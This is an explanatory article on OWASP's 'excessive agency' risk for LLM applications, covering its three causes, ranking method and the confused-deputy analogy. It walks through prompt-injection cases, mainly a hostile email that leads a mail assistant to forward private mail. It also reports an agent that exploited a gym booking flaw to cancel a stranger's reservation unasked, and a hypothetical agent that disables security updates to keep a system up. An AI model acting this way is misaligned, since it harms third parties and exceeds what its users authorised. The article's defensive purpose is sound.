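# Excessive agency in security frameworks for language-model applications

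## What "excessive agency" means

Excessive agency is a security weakness in which software built on a large language model (LLM) can do more to other computer systems than its job requires. A bad output from the model can then turn into a damaging action. The term comes from the Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit foundation that publishes community-written guidance on software security. OWASP's original Top 10 ranks the worst risks in web applications, and Real Python's *OWASP LLM Top 10* explains that a newer list does the same for LLM applications. Excessive agency has appeared in every edition of the newer list since 2023 and ranks third in the latest, from August 2026.

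### Models, tools, permissions and prompt injection

A language model takes in text and produces text. It cannot delete a file or send a message on its own. A language-model application is the ordinary software around the model, which assembles the model's input, collects the output and does something with it. A simple chatbot, for example, shows the output on a screen.

Many applications also give the model tools. A tool is a function or connection that lets the model act on another system, such as a mail server or a database. The developer lists the available tools in the model's input. To use one, the model writes the tool's name and the values to use as text. The application's code then makes the call and returns the result to the model as further input. An application is an agent if this process usually runs over several steps, with the model choosing each action based on the last result.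 The Isle of Man Cyber Security Centre gives searching documents, sending emails and updating records as examples of what agents do.

A permission is a right that a tool has on the system it connects to. For example, a database tool logs in under some identity, and the database's settings determine what that identity may do, regardless of what the model writes.

Prompt injection is input text that changes a model's behavior against the wishes of its developer or user. The user may type the text (direct injection), or the model may encounter it in material it reads while working, such as a web page or an email (indirect injection). No reliable prevention exists, according to the security firm Citadelo's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026), and OWASP now advises developers to assume that an injection will eventually succeed when they design the surrounding system.

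### OWASP's definition

OWASP's *LLM06:2025 Excessive Agency*, the fullest statement on its website, defines excessive agency as the vulnerability that lets damaging actions follow from "unexpected, ambiguous or manipulated outputs" of a model, whatever made the model go wrong. The cause may be a poor model, a harmless but badly written prompt that led the model to make something up, or instructions that an attacker injected directly or through a compromised tool or fellow agent.

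The important part of the definition is that it applies whatever caused the model to malfunction, because this puts the fault in the application. Suppose one model hallucinates a reason to delete a folder, and another deletes it because an attacker planted an instruction. The damage is the same, and removing the delete function would prevent it in both cases. Prompt injection, which has its own entry at the top of the list, is only one possible cause of such damage.

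OWASP also distinguishes excessive agency from improper output handling, in which an application passes on the model's output without enough scrutiny, for instance by putting text that contains hostile code straight into a web page. With excessive agency, the output can be well formed, such as a valid call to a tool that the model should never have had.

The damage depends on what the application can access. OWASP describes possible effects on confidentiality (secrets leak), integrity (data is altered) and availability (a service stops working).

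### The three causes

OWASP traces the vulnerability to one or more of three root causes.

**Excessive functionality** means that the agent has tools, or functions within tools, that its intended job does not need. In OWASP's first example, a developer wants an agent to read documents from a repository but picks a third-party tool that can also modify and delete them. In another, developers try out a tool, replace it with a better one and leave the old one connected. In a third, a tool meant to run one specific shell command (a typed instruction to the operating system) fails to block other commands. OWASP therefore advises against open-ended tools. An agent that has to write a file should get a tool that writes files, since a shell would let it do almost anything else as well.

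**Excessive permissions** means that a tool has broader rights on other systems than it needs. OWASP's first example is a tool for reading data that connects to a database with an identity that can read records (SELECT) but also change, add and delete them. These permissions are excessive even if the tool's own code only reads. The second example is a tool for reading the current user's documents that connects through a privileged account with access to every user's files. The tool needs to read files, but not those of other users. Both cases violate least privilege, the security principle that a program should have only the rights its task requires.

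**Excessive autonomy** means that high-impact actions go ahead without independent verification or approval. OWASP's example is a tool that deletes a user's documents without asking the user to confirm. The verification needs to be independent because whatever corrupted the model's output may also corrupt the model's own check of it. OWASP therefore recommends that a human approve such actions and that the downstream system enforce authorisation "rather than relying on an LLM to decide".

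The same deleted document may count as a case of excessive functionality or excessive permissions, but a developer fixes the first in the tool and the second in the account or system behind it. A delete function that runs on a read-only login produces an error message. If a tool can only read but its login has delete rights, those rights do no harm until somebody adds a delete function or an attacker finds a way to pass commands through. Damage happens only when the agent has a function that requests the action and a right that allows it, and nobody intervenes. Not all of these have to be excessive. A tool meant for deleting files legitimately has both the function and the right, and may lack only a confirmation step.

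### The mailbox example

OWASP illustrates all three causes with one scenario. A personal assistant has access to a user's mailbox to summarise incoming mail. This only requires reading mail, but the developer has chosen a ready-made mail tool that can also send messages.

An attacker sends the user an email containing instructions for the model to search the inbox for sensitive information and forward it to the attacker's address. When the assistant fetches the email to summarise it, those instructions enter the model's input. The model then outputs calls to search the mailbox and send a message, and the application carries them out. The user doesn't have to click on anything, and nobody breaks into the mail server. Every call uses a valid login, and every function works as its makers intended.

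OWASP offers three fixes, one for each cause:

- The developer can use a tool that only reads mail. The model can still write out a request to send, but no code exists to carry it out. This removes the excessive functionality.
- The assistant can log in with a read-only scope under OAuth, a standard through which a user gives an application limited access to an account. The send function is still there, but the mail service refuses the request. This removes the excessive permissions.
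- The user can review every drafted message and press "send" by hand. This removes the excessive autonomy.

OWASP joins the three measures with "and/or", and any one of them can stop the theft. The first two are stronger because they make sending impossible through this tool or login, whatever the user does, while the third depends on the user noticing that something is wrong with the draft.

The third fix, review, also fits the example a little awkwardly, because an assistant that only summarises mail has no reason to draft any. It becomes useful if the owner wants the assistant to answer routine messages as well. Sending is then part of the intended operation, so neither the function nor the right to send is excessive, and the first two fixes would stop the assistant from doing its job. The malicious email is still just as dangerous, and review is the only one of the three fixes left to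 guard against it.

None of the fixes prevents the injection itself. The model still reads the attacker's text and may still produce a false summary, which is a different problem on OWASP's list. OWASP adds that limiting the rate of sending would reduce the damage but not prevent the attack. A limit would help little here, since a single message can contain a password. The suggestion makes more sense given an earlier version of the story.

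### How the wording changed from 2023 to 2026

In the 2023 entry, *LLM08: Excessive Agency*, a malicious email makes the assistant send spam from the user's account. Capping the number of messages limits the damage from such an attack. In the 2025 version, OWASP changed the attack to theft of private mail but kept the advice on rate limits. The other wording changes are small, but one is important.

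| | 2023 (LLM08) | 2025 (LLM06) | 2026 (LLM03) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Usual word for a tool | plugin | extension | tool |
| Outputs that lead to damage | unexpected or ambiguous | unexpected, ambiguous or manipulated | as in 2025 |
| Actions for a human to approve | all | high-impact | high-impact |
| Root causes | functionality, permissions, autonomy | the same | the same |

The word "manipulated" makes attacks part of the definition itself, although the 2023 text already listed prompt injection and malicious plugins as possible causes of a malfunction. The 2025 text also reflects the spread of agents. OWASP added a sentence about systems that call a model repeatedly and feed earlier outputs into later calls, and it added compromised peer agents to the list of triggers.

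The most important change in 2025 concerns human approval. The 2023 text was slightly inconsistent. It described the fault as a failure to check high-impact actions, but recommended human approval of all actions. In 2025 OWASP referred only to high-impact actions in both places. This is more practical, because few people would use an assistant that asks before every step. But the third cause now depends entirely on the meaning of "high-impact", which OWASP illustrates (deleting documents, posting on social media) but does not define. Citadelo, in a checklist based on the 2026 edition, gives its own examples: sending, deleting, paying, deploying code and changing permissions.

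The list grew from 46 pages to 122 in 2026, but the substance of this entry hardly changed. Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* gives the 2026 definition in the same terms as the 2025 one, with the same three causes, and Citadelo found little change in the recommended countermeasures. The entry nevertheless rose from eighth place to sixth to third. Because OWASP added nothing in particular to the text, the Japanese security company NTT Data Intellilink (2026) infers that practice has caught up with a risk people had already described. The rise is also partly due to the ranking method, which now gives weight to recorded incidents.

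Citadelo also retells the mailbox story for 2026, with a different fault in permissions. Its summarising tool again has an unnecessary send function and no confirmation step. OWASP's tool had permission to send mail as well as read it, whereas Citadelo's does not run under the requesting user's identity, so an attacker could send mail as any user. A read-only login would fix both, but if an assistant has to send mail, only a login tied to its own user would keep it out of other people's accounts.

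### The separate list for agents

The only real addition to the 2026 entry is a reference to OWASP's Top 10 for Agentic Applications, published in December 2025 with contributions from more than 100 researchers, practitioners and companies, by OWASP's own count (OWASP, 2025). In *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications*, its leaders, Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario, wrote that the project had already covered excessive agency but needed to go deeper once chatbots had given way to systems that plan and act. *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026), by the software-security company Invicti, explains that the LLM list covers models used as components inside an application, while the agentic list covers models that act, with tools to invoke, memory that lasts between sessions and downstream consequences. Excessive agency falls on the border between the two, and OWASP tells developers whose applications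 are near that border to read both lists.

The first three entries of the agentic list cover much of the same material but divide it differently. Sotiropoulos (2026) explains each entry with a case in *Agentic Security*.

*Agent goal hijack* means steering an agent towards someone else's objective. For example, an attacker hides a request in an email thread for the full conversation and earlier attachments. When the user later asks Microsoft's Copilot assistant to summarise the thread, the agent follows the hidden request and sends the files outside the company. This closely resembles the mailbox example. In the LLM list, OWASP attributes such a theft to what the developer let the agent do, but in the agentic list it classifies the theft as an attack on the agent's goal.

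*Tool misuse and exploitation* is the harmful use of legitimate tools. Sotiropoulos describes a tool that accepts plain-language requests, such as one to clean out old items and provide a summary. An attacker's input leads the agent to treat valid records as old, delete them, and send the affected data out with its permitted email tool, all within policy. If the agent's job includes clearing records and sending reports, its functions and permissions are not excessive, so only excessive autonomy clearly applies among OWASP's three older causes.

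*Identity and privilege abuse* covers agents that gain more authority than they should have. For example, a coding assistant holds a powerful access token for GitHub, a site that stores source code. During a handover, the token leaks to a second agent with lower privileges, and an attacker's request to that agent makes a private repository public or deletes it. Sotiropoulos calls the second agent a confused deputy, the security term for a program whose legitimate authority is misused by someone with less authority. The older category of excessive permissions describes a login whose access was too broad from the start. Here the agent gains the excess authority while the system is running, so an inspection at installation could miss it.

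No single entry among the agentic list's ten replaces excessive autonomy. Parts of it appear in an entry on people who trust an agent's confident explanations and approve something harmful, and in another on rogue agents, which depart from their purpose and may do so without any attacker. The list instead offers a principle, "least agency". According to TechRepublic's *OWASP Drops First AI Agent Risk List*, this means an agent should get only the minimum autonomy it needs for safe, bounded tasks. *Why Your AI Agents Need an Identity Layer* (2026), from the identity-software company Auth0, says that least privilege restricts what an agent can access, while least agency also restricts its freedom to act.

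Under the LLM list, the test for autonomy is whether a high-impact action had an independent check, whereas under least agency the task must justify the autonomy itself. An assistant that takes forty trivial steps without asking anybody passes the first test but could fail the second if a fixed script would have done the job.

### Why a regulator might want these categories

Some proposals for governing AI would allow only systems that people use as tools and ban those that pursue goals on their own. Others would cap autonomy. Either kind of rule needs an autonomy criterion, which is a test of whether a system is too autonomous to be lawful or must meet extra requirements. The word "autonomous" is not enough by itself, because a thermostat works for years without supervision, while a highly capable agent may need a person's approval before every purchase.

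OWASP's categories are ready-made candidates for legislation. Security teams already work with them, and an inspector could check much of what they require against ordinary records, such as the list of connected tools, the rights of each account, and whether there is an approval step, without looking inside the model or establishing what it was "trying" to do. When OWASP (2026) announced the new edition, the list's founder, Steve Wilson, called for enforceable controls on what AI systems can "access, decide and do", and a legislator could adopt that phrase almost unchanged.

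Such a rule could also fill a gap. Constantin (2026), in *The hardest AI security problems...*, points out that the European Union's Cyber Resilience Act governs products, not how someone deploys an agent. Since 11 September 2026, the Act has required manufacturers to report an actively exploited vulnerability within 24 hours. But the mail tool with the send function need not be a defective product. It becomes excessive when a developer connects it to an assistant that only needs to read mail.

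That same dependence on context is also the difficulty. OWASP wrote for engineers who know what their application is for and want it to be safe. Two of the three categories measure excess against the intended job, so defining the job more broadly makes the excess disappear. A company that describes its mail summariser as a correspondence manager makes the send function necessary without changing the code. An agent that runs a whole business unattended for a week might have no unnecessary functions or permissions, while a simple summariser with one forgotten plugin fails, even though a cap on autonomy is presumably aimed at the agent. Only the third category concerns action without a human check, and it depends on the term "high-impact", which is undefined. An engineer can settle such points by judgment, case by case, but it is much less clear that a court could do so when the developer benefits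 from a broad description of the job.

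## How OWASP ranks the risk and what incidents show

Until 2026, OWASP ranked the risks on its LLM list solely by practitioners' judgment. For the 2026 edition, it also collected thousands of incident records and gave them a quarter of the weight. The ranking method matters because a legislator might cite excessive agency's rise to third place as evidence that the risk is large and growing.

### How OWASP made the 2026 list

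Hundreds of practitioners voted on which risks matter most, and their vote makes up three-quarters of the ranking. For the other quarter, the project gathered 7,714 records from public vulnerability databases and a database of AI harms, then built programs called classifiers to sort them into categories. Steve Wilson, the list's founder, says in an article by the security company ReversingLabs that 6,639 of the records had enough detail to sort. The project left out the other 1,075, about 14%.

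The project leaders kept the vote dominant because they regard the list as a consensus product and did not want one noisy year of incidents to override the judgment of hundreds of people. They say giving incident data a quarter of the weight is enough to move an entry by a tier when the vote and the data differ widely. Wilson said that OWASP had never before had enough data to use this way, and that the risks were purely theoretical when it made the first list.

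| Risk | 2025 place | 2026 place | Vote compared with incidents |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Prompt injection | 1 | 1 | First in the vote, outside the top ten on incidents |
| Sensitive information disclosure | 2 | 2 | Close agreement |
| Excessive agency | 6 | 3 | Close agreement |
| Misinformation | 9 | 7 | Near the bottom of the vote, near the top on incidents |

Invicti writes that the vote and the data agree most clearly on excessive agency, and Michael Bargury, co-founder of the agent-security company Zenity, says the same in OWASP's announcement. These statements are weaker support than they seem, because both companies sell security products and both statements describe the same OWASP analysis. Invicti also calls sensitive information disclosure the one entry where vote and data "fully agree", which seems to conflict with its statement about excessive agency.

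If the two agree on excessive agency, the practitioners' vote alone would have put it at about third, and the incidents are more supporting evidence for its rise than the cause of it. A risk can also rise on this list without incidents. Unbounded consumption, in which an application runs up uncontrolled computing costs, climbed four places, more than excessive agency did, and the security company Mend.io attributes that climb to the vote.

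### Where the vote and the incidents disagree

Prompt injection would not have made the top ten on incidents alone. According to OWASP, as quoted in Infosecurity Magazine, teams fight injection hard, so "fewer clean exploits reach a public database". OWASP calls this a defense effect.

That is plausible, but a low count could have other causes. Successful injections may be rarer than practitioners believe, or the classifiers may have filed many of them under their consequences, such as a leak or an unauthorised deletion. In that case, some of the incidents missing from the prompt injection count would be the same ones that support excessive agency's high rank. If defenses lower the count for prompt injection, they should also lower it for excessive agency, because companies restrict their agents' permissions too, and the attacks those restrictions stop never reach a database.

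By contrast, OWASP argues that voters underrate misinformation, because a model's wrong answer now often leads directly to a wrong action. In Invicti's example, a coding assistant invents a vulnerability and files a critical ticket, and an engineer spends three hours looking for a problem that doesn't exist. The data count incidents but don't measure their cost, so they cannot support the conclusion Mend.io draws from them, that the most expensive failures involve no attacker.

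The example is also hard to categorize, because the assistant used a tool to act on a false output without anybody checking. If filing a critical ticket counts as a high-impact action, this is excessive autonomy as well as misinformation.

### How incidents reach a public database

Vulnerability databases assign identifiers to reported flaws in products, whether or not anyone has exploited them. Databases of AI incidents record harm instead. Paeth, Atherton and colleagues, who reviewed more than 750 cases in the AI Incident Database, define AI incidents as "harm events to individuals and society". A corpus drawn from both types of database therefore probably includes some flaws that hurt nobody and some harms that didn't involve a product flaw.

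Excessive agency can easily go unreported as either a software flaw or a public harm. The mail tool in the mailbox example works as intended, so its maker has no flaw to report. If the company that connected it notices the mistake and quietly removes the send function, there is no public harm to report either. Researchers who break into a popular agent, however, usually want to publish. The record therefore probably contains too many demonstrations against well-known products and too few ordinary mistakes inside companies.

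A separate public dataset, *GenAI & Agentic AI Security Incidents*, uses the word "incident" broadly. Its developer, who uses the name emmanuelgjr, includes real breaches, disclosed vulnerabilities, researchers' demonstrations and findings from authorised test attacks. The dataset also has one entry for each type of test in garak, a program that scans language models for weaknesses. Its announcement gives a total of 7,725 entries, which is close to OWASP's figure, but there is no sign that OWASP used it. Any count of incidents also depends on the rules for merging duplicates, which the developer had to write because one event can appear as a vendor's notice, a vulnerability record and a news story.

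Even a perfect collection of incidents would not show whether agents have become more dangerous, because that requires a rate of incidents per agent in use or per action taken. Jeremy London of Keeper Security says in the ReversingLabs article that most LLM applications were simple chat interfaces or single-step tools when the list began, but agents were the norm by 2026. With so many more agents in use, incidents would have risen even if each agent had become somewhat safer.

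### One incident, several labels

A classifier could correctly apply three labels to a report of the mailbox theft: prompt injection (the attacker's email), excessive agency (the unnecessary send function) and sensitive information disclosure (the leaked mail).

OWASP's diagram of the 2026 list makes the overlap explicit. Eric (2026), in *OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications 全覽*, describes it as concentric rings, with the ways into a system in the outer ring, amplifiers that make an attack worse in the middle ring, and the resulting harms in the centre. Excessive agency is an amplifier, with a dashed outline because it can also be a way in, for example through a compromised tool. Different entries therefore describe how the same event began, what made it serious and what damage it did.

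If the classifiers gave each incident a single label, the totals depend on whether they prioritised the trigger or the weakness in the application. The mailbox theft would count as prompt injection under the first rule and as excessive agency under the second. If they allowed several labels, as emmanuelgjr's dataset does, the theft counts towards both entries, so their totals are not separate evidence. Neither OWASP's announcement nor Wilson's account of the classifiers states which method the project used.

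NTT Data Intellilink quotes an example from OWASP's 2026 entry on prompt injection, in which an attacker plants text in a support ticket or an issue tracker. The user's model reads the text and uses its own elevated credentials to copy out code repositories or dump a database, which the attacker could not have done directly. OWASP files the case under prompt injection, which triggers the attack, although the damage depends on what those credentials allow.

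Elsewhere, OWASP has used the label loosely. Its quarterly roundups, which are separate from the ranking, assign "selected" incidents to its categories. According to the news site Claw Times, one roundup listed an attack on Mexican government agencies under excessive agency, among other labels. The attackers had used Anthropic's model Claude to automate reconnaissance and develop exploits, and the operation exposed about 150 gigabytes of tax and voter data. But the attackers were using the model as their own tool, and it did what they wanted. No agency had deployed an assistant with more functions or permissions than its job needed. If such cases count, the category includes almost any serious misuse of a capable model.

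Whether agency is excessive depends on the application's intended job, so classifying a case also requires knowing what that job was. A reader may learn from a short vulnerability notice that an agent deleted records, but not whether deleting them was part of its job.

### Error rates

A modest error rate can badly distort the count for a category. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose 600 of the 6,639 incidents are truly cases of excessive agency. A classifier that finds 90% of them (540) and wrongly applies the label to 5% of the other 6,039 (302) would report 842 cases. That is 40% too many, and more than a third of the reported cases would be wrong. A classifier could just as well undercount, and readers cannot correct for the error without measured error rates.

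Neither OWASP's announcement nor Wilson, in the ReversingLabs article, gives an error rate or reports how often the classifiers agreed with human raters. MIT gives more information about its own incident tracker, which uses a language model to classify reports from the AI Incident Database. It says the tool agrees with the consensus of human experts about as well as two independent experts agree with each other, and that some misclassifications probably remain. It also warns of sampling bias, because people submit reports voluntarily. MIT's comparison gives readers something to check, but it is weak evidence of accuracy if experts often disagree with each other, as they may when categories overlap as much as OWASP's do.

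### A ranking of priorities

Three-quarters of OWASP's ranking reflects what practitioners think deserves attention, and the rest reflects how often certain kinds of event appear in public databases. The ranking measures neither the probability of a harm nor its severity, which are usually combined to define risk.

The ranking also doesn't measure how far apart the risks are, so excessive agency could be almost level with second place or far behind it. An entry's rank depends on the other entries too, so it can rise without becoming more dangerous. Improper output handling fell from fifth to last, and Advait Patel, who created OWASP's DockSec tool, told ReversingLabs that it fell because everything above it had become more urgent.

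The ranking does not follow from a weighted average of each risk's places in the vote and the incident record. Prompt injection came first in the vote and eleventh at best on incidents, so it would score at least 0.75 × 1 + 0.25 × 11 = 3.5, where lower is better. If sensitive information disclosure came about second in both, it would score about 2 and take the top place. OWASP presumably combined finer scores, in which a large lead in the vote counts for more, or made some allowance for the defense effect.

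The list is still useful. A security team with limited time can reasonably start with the weaknesses that worry experienced colleagues and also appear in recorded incidents. The ranking also gives legislators a good reason to look at agents' tools and permissions. But they cannot use it to estimate how much harm a given restriction would prevent, and they cannot determine from the incidents how much autonomy is too much.

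### Maccherone's objection

Larry Maccherone, founder and chief technology officer of Lumenize, doubts that excessive agency deserves its high ranking. He says in the ReversingLabs article that "The cure for excessive agency is more agency", as long as it is directed at the right thing. He argues that a system can repair itself only if the AI has enough agency to do the repairs, with people giving high-level direction. In his view, cutting that agency for safety also makes the system less able to find and close its own security gaps, and leaves an organisation with something less capable and less secure.

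Maccherone accepts the principle of containing damage but expects companies to respond with more and more gates and approval steps. Reviewers can inspect ordinary software before release because it stays the same afterwards. An agent generates its behavior on each run, so reviewers cannot approve that behavior in advance. Maccherone would rather detect failures quickly, find their cause and let the system adapt.

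The 2026 OWASP document advises developers to stop "trying to build a model that cannot be fooled" and instead build the surrounding system so that "nothing important breaks" when the model is fooled. Dave Hayes of the identity-software company FusionAuth explains that a model's response to hostile input is probabilistic, but the permissions around it can work the same way every time. Mend.io adds that a component cannot limit its own damage. This applies to self-repair, since an agent allowed to rewrite its own access rules can also remove them after an attacker has fooled it.

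Neither side has measured the trade-off. Maccherone doesn't name any system that became safer when its owners gave it more agency, and a collection of incidents isn't a comparison of restricted and unrestricted agents.

His argument is strongest against approval steps, which slow down every repair. It is much weaker against the other controls Wilson recommends, which Constantin lists as read-only tools, requests made under the user's own limited identity, and a checkpoint that enforces policy between the model and other systems. An agent that repairs a web server must edit the server's code and restart it, but it does not need to read the payroll. Where repair is part of the agent's job, the rights it needs for that are not excessive, but "keeping itself secure" is broad enough to justify access to almost anything. A rule that accepted self-repair as a purpose would have to state which systems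 the agent may repair, and whether they include its own access controls.

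## The confused deputy and where the comparison fails

OWASP's advice to give an agent only the tools and rights it needs applies the principle of least privilege, which dates from 1975 and carries over well to AI agents. Security writers also compare a hijacked agent to a "confused deputy", a term from 1988. This comparison covers only some of the harm agents do, because it applies only when somebody misleads the agent.

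### Least privilege

Saltzer and Schroeder's *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975) proposed eight design principles for shared computers. One was least privilege, which they applied to users as well as programs. They wrote that its main benefit is limiting the damage from an accident or error. It also makes misuse of privileges less likely and leaves investigators fewer programs to check when misuse happens.

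Two of OWASP's three categories restate this principle. MITRE's *CWE-250*, an entry in a public catalogue of software weaknesses, lists "Excessive Agency" as another term for running with unnecessary privileges. It mentions excessive functionality and excessive permissions but not excessive autonomy. That makes sense, because limiting rights to the minimum doesn't determine whether a person should confirm each use of them.

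MITRE also notes that people interpret "least privilege" in several ways. One open question is how long the job lasts. A mail assistant could have permission to send messages all year or only just after its user approves a reply, and a developer could defend either as the least it needs. Saltzer and Schroeder wrote that their principles "serve best as warnings" rather than absolute rules, and that a violation is a reason to review a design carefully. A law that required least privilege would need to be much more exact.

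### Hardy's compiler

The term "confused deputy" comes from Norm Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* (1988), which tells a "nearly true story" set about eleven years earlier at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers.

1. Tymshare kept a compiler, a program that translates source code into a form the machine can run, in a system directory called SYSX. Users could give the compiler the name of a file to receive debugging output.
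2. Tymshare wanted statistics on which features of the programming language people used. It gave the compiler a licence to write files in SYSX, so that it could update a statistics file there.
3. The billing records were also in SYSX. A user learned the name of the billing file and gave it to the compiler as the place for the debugging output.
4. The compiler asked the operating system to open that file for writing. The operating system found that the compiler had a licence for SYSX and agreed. Debugging output overwrote the billing records.

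It is hard to say which part was at fault. The compiler could have refused to write in other directories, but users had good reasons to send output there. It could have refused the billing file by name, but SYSX held other sensitive files, and somebody would have had to update the compiler for each new one. Hardy points out that the code was correct when its programmers wrote it. It became wrong when Tymshare added the licence, and nobody could have noticed without examining every case where the compiler wrote a file.

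Hardy argues that the compiler had authority from two sources, the user who ran it and its own licence, and no way to separate them. It should have written the statistics under the licence and the debugging output under the user's authority. But when it called the operating system to open a file, it could not specify which authority it was using.

Tymshare first added a command that let a program "switch hats" and choose one of its two authorities. A request to open the billing file under the user's authority would then fail, as it should. However, some programs needed more than two authorities, and some of those authorities had nothing to do with files.

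Hardy preferred capabilities, which are unforgeable tickets that each identify a resource and prove the right to use it. The compiler would hold a ticket for the statistics file, and the user would give it another for the debugging output. A user with no right to the billing file would have no ticket for it, and could not gain access just by knowing its name.

Least privilege alone would not have been enough. The compiler had a licence to write to a whole directory but needed to write its statistics to only one file, so a narrower licence would have saved the billing records. But a user could still have destroyed the statistics by naming that file as the destination for debugging output. The compiler would then have used a right it needed for the wrong purpose, which a check for unnecessary rights would not have found.

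### An agent that reads a hostile email

The mailbox theft matches Hardy's story closely.

| | Compiler | Mail assistant |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Authority of the deputy | Licence to write in SYSX | Login to the user's mailbox |
| Party with less authority | User who runs the compiler | Stranger who sends an email |
| What that party supplies | A file name | Instructions in the email |
| Damage | Lost billing records | Private mail sent to the stranger |

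One difference is that Tymshare's user was entitled to run the compiler and tell it where to put the output, while the stranger had no right to instruct the assistant at all.

A more serious difference is that a model receives its developer's instructions, the user's request and the stranger's email as one stream of text, and any part of that stream can change what the model does next. The compiler received the file name as a separate argument. A malicious name could send the output to the wrong place, but it could not turn the compiler into a program that searches for passwords.

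David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, compares prompt injection with SQL injection in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (2025). In SQL injection, an attacker types database commands into a web form. Developers can stop this completely by sending commands and data to the database separately. They cannot do the same for a language model, which only predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) from all the text so far. If a job applicant's CV contains a hidden instruction to approve the application, the model has no built-in way to treat that instruction as data. David C therefore calls the model an "inherently confusable deputy". Engineers can fix a classical confused deputy, but they can only make a model's confusion rarer and less harmful.

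This weakens Hardy's remedy. Suppose the mail assistant holds separate capabilities for reading the inbox and sending a message. A hostile email can lead the model to use the sending capability, which is valid. Capabilities worked for the compiler because its code would always use the statistics capability for statistics. There is no such guarantee with a model, so capabilities limit what an agent can reach but not what it uses them for.

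The separation therefore has to happen outside the model. David C recommends that when a model processes text from some party, its privileges should drop to that party's. A stranger has no right to search the user's mailbox, so the assistant should not have that right while it reads the stranger's email. This stops the theft but makes useful work harder. An assistant that looks up earlier messages to answer a customer's question has to read the customer's text while holding rights the customer doesn't have.

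*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) proposes authorizing or refusing each tool call using two kinds of record, one of who delegated authority to whom and the other of where the content behind the call came from. An inbox belongs in both because the agent needs authority to read it and an attacker can write to it.

The second record is hard to produce. *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (Siu, He and colleagues, 2026) defines a function that would identify which inputs contained the instructions behind an action. This is close to what Hardy's compiler could not express. The paper treats the function as an ideal that real defenses can only approximate, because engineers would have to infer its output from the workings of a neural network.

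### The procurement agent and the patching agent

The Australian Signals Directorate and cyber agencies from the other Five Eyes countries (Canada, New Zealand, the UK and the US) describe two relevant scenarios in their 2026 guidance, *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*.

In the first, an organisation has an agent that approves purchases and writes to vendors. To save trouble, the organisation gives it broad access to financial systems, email and contracts, and reviews those permissions only once, at deployment. An attacker compromises a low-risk tool that the agent uses, then uses carefully written requests to get the agent to change contracts and approve payments. The logs look legitimate because they show a trusted agent doing its usual work.

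The agencies rightly call this a confused deputy, because the request comes from a party with no right to approve payments and the agent carries it out with its own authority. Cutting the agent's access to a minimum would protect whatever it doesn't need, but it wouldn't protect payments, because approving them is the agent's job. Somebody has to check each payment request and its source, and the agencies recommend checking authorisation at every request instead of once at the start.

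In the second scenario, an agent that installs software patches can write to the entire file system. A malicious insider asks it to apply a patch everywhere and also to "clean up the firewall logs". The agent does both, although the insider does not belong to the IT group that has the necessary privileges.

The agencies list this scenario under behavior risks and don't call it a "confused deputy", but it resembles Hardy's case even more closely than the procurement scenario does. In both cases, an ordinary user runs a privileged program and names something he has no right to touch. The insider doesn't hide instructions in a document, and the model interprets his request correctly. The deletion would fail if the agent had to use the insider's own rights.

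It would also fail if the agent had no write access to logs, a restriction the agencies recommend elsewhere in the same guidance. They also advise holding any request to delete logs until a human approves it. Either measure works without anyone deciding whether the problem lies in the agent's behavior or in its privileges. A rule that applied only to cases labelled "confused deputy" would not cover the patching agent.

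### The gym booking

In August 2026, Australian media reported a case that involved no attacker or malicious insider. According to Android Authority's *AI agent hacks gym booking system* (2026), an employee of an Australian AI company asked OpenClaw, an agent running on Anthropic's model Claude, to book a gym class. The agent found a flaw in the booking system and reserved classes months further ahead than the gym allowed.

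The user then asked the agent to move him up a waitlist. Axios' *Tenacious AI agents expose dark side of machine autonomy* (2026) reports that the agent found the system did not stop one user from cancelling another's reservation, and used this to remove a stranger from the list. The user had not asked the agent to remove anyone, and the agent could not undo the removal.

The Australian Signals Directorate (2026) cited the case as an example of goal misalignment and specification gaming, in which an agent achieves its objective through a loophole that conflicts with what the user intended. The OECD's incident record, *Claude AI Agent Hacks Melbourne Gym Booking System, Cancels User's Reservation* (2026), instead describes the AI system as "used and misused". "Misused" fits poorly, since the user made an ordinary request. The request was slightly awkward, though, because a waitlist moves when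 somebody drops out, so the agent could do little within the rules except wait or ask the gym for help.

The agent was not a confused deputy, because nobody with less authority had misdirected it. MITRE's *Unintended Proxy or Intermediary ('Confused Deputy')* defines the weakness as passing on a request without sufficiently preserving its original source, so somebody else must have made the request. Newer work on agents assumes an attacker. In *Delegation Without Trust* (2026), for example, the confused deputy is an agent that an attacker manipulates through injected content, and the other listed threats, such as stolen credentials, also involve an adversary.

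If there was a confused deputy in the gym case, it was the booking system. It had authority over everyone's reservations and used it for a customer who had no right to cancel a stranger's place. The agent was in the position of Tymshare's user, who got a privileged program to do what he was not allowed to do himself. Hardy's analysis therefore identifies a fault in the gym's software but doesn't explain why the agent exploited it.

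The four security properties that Siu and colleagues propose also don't clearly rule out this case. Three are met, because the instruction came from an authenticated user, moving up the waitlist was his objective, and removing somebody ahead of him served that objective. The remaining one, that access must respect permission boundaries, could rule it out only if the check used the permissions the gym meant to set, since the gym's software allowed the cancellation.

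### Misdirected and self-directed harm

Harm is misdirected if somebody with less authority steers the agent into it, as in the mailbox theft, and self-directed if nobody does. In self-directed harm, the agent may make a mistake, such as inventing a reason to delete a folder, or it may pursue its assigned goal in an unwanted way. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners describe, for example, an agent given the goal of maximising a system's uptime that disables security updates because they require restarts.

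Defenses that look for foreign instructions don't stop harm that an agent causes on its own initiative. David C's rule doesn't stop it either, at least in the gym case, because the request came from the account's owner.

The two kinds of harm can also have different victims. In the mailbox theft, the victim is the assistant's own user, who has good reason to want tighter permissions. The gym agent harmed a stranger, and its user could gain a better place on the list. Companies will often restrict their agents to protect themselves, but they have less reason to prevent harm to others that benefits their customers. A legal rule could add the most in these cases, but the confused deputy is also least useful there as a model for one.

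### Whether limits on authority still help

OWASP can reply that its definition of excessive agency applies whatever made the model malfunction. The definition also covers "unexpected" outputs, so it includes the gym agent's cancellation even if competently doing what the user asked doesn't count as a malfunction.

The reply is correct for the uptime agent. If the agent's account could not change the update settings, it could not disable updates, whether or not an attacker was involved.

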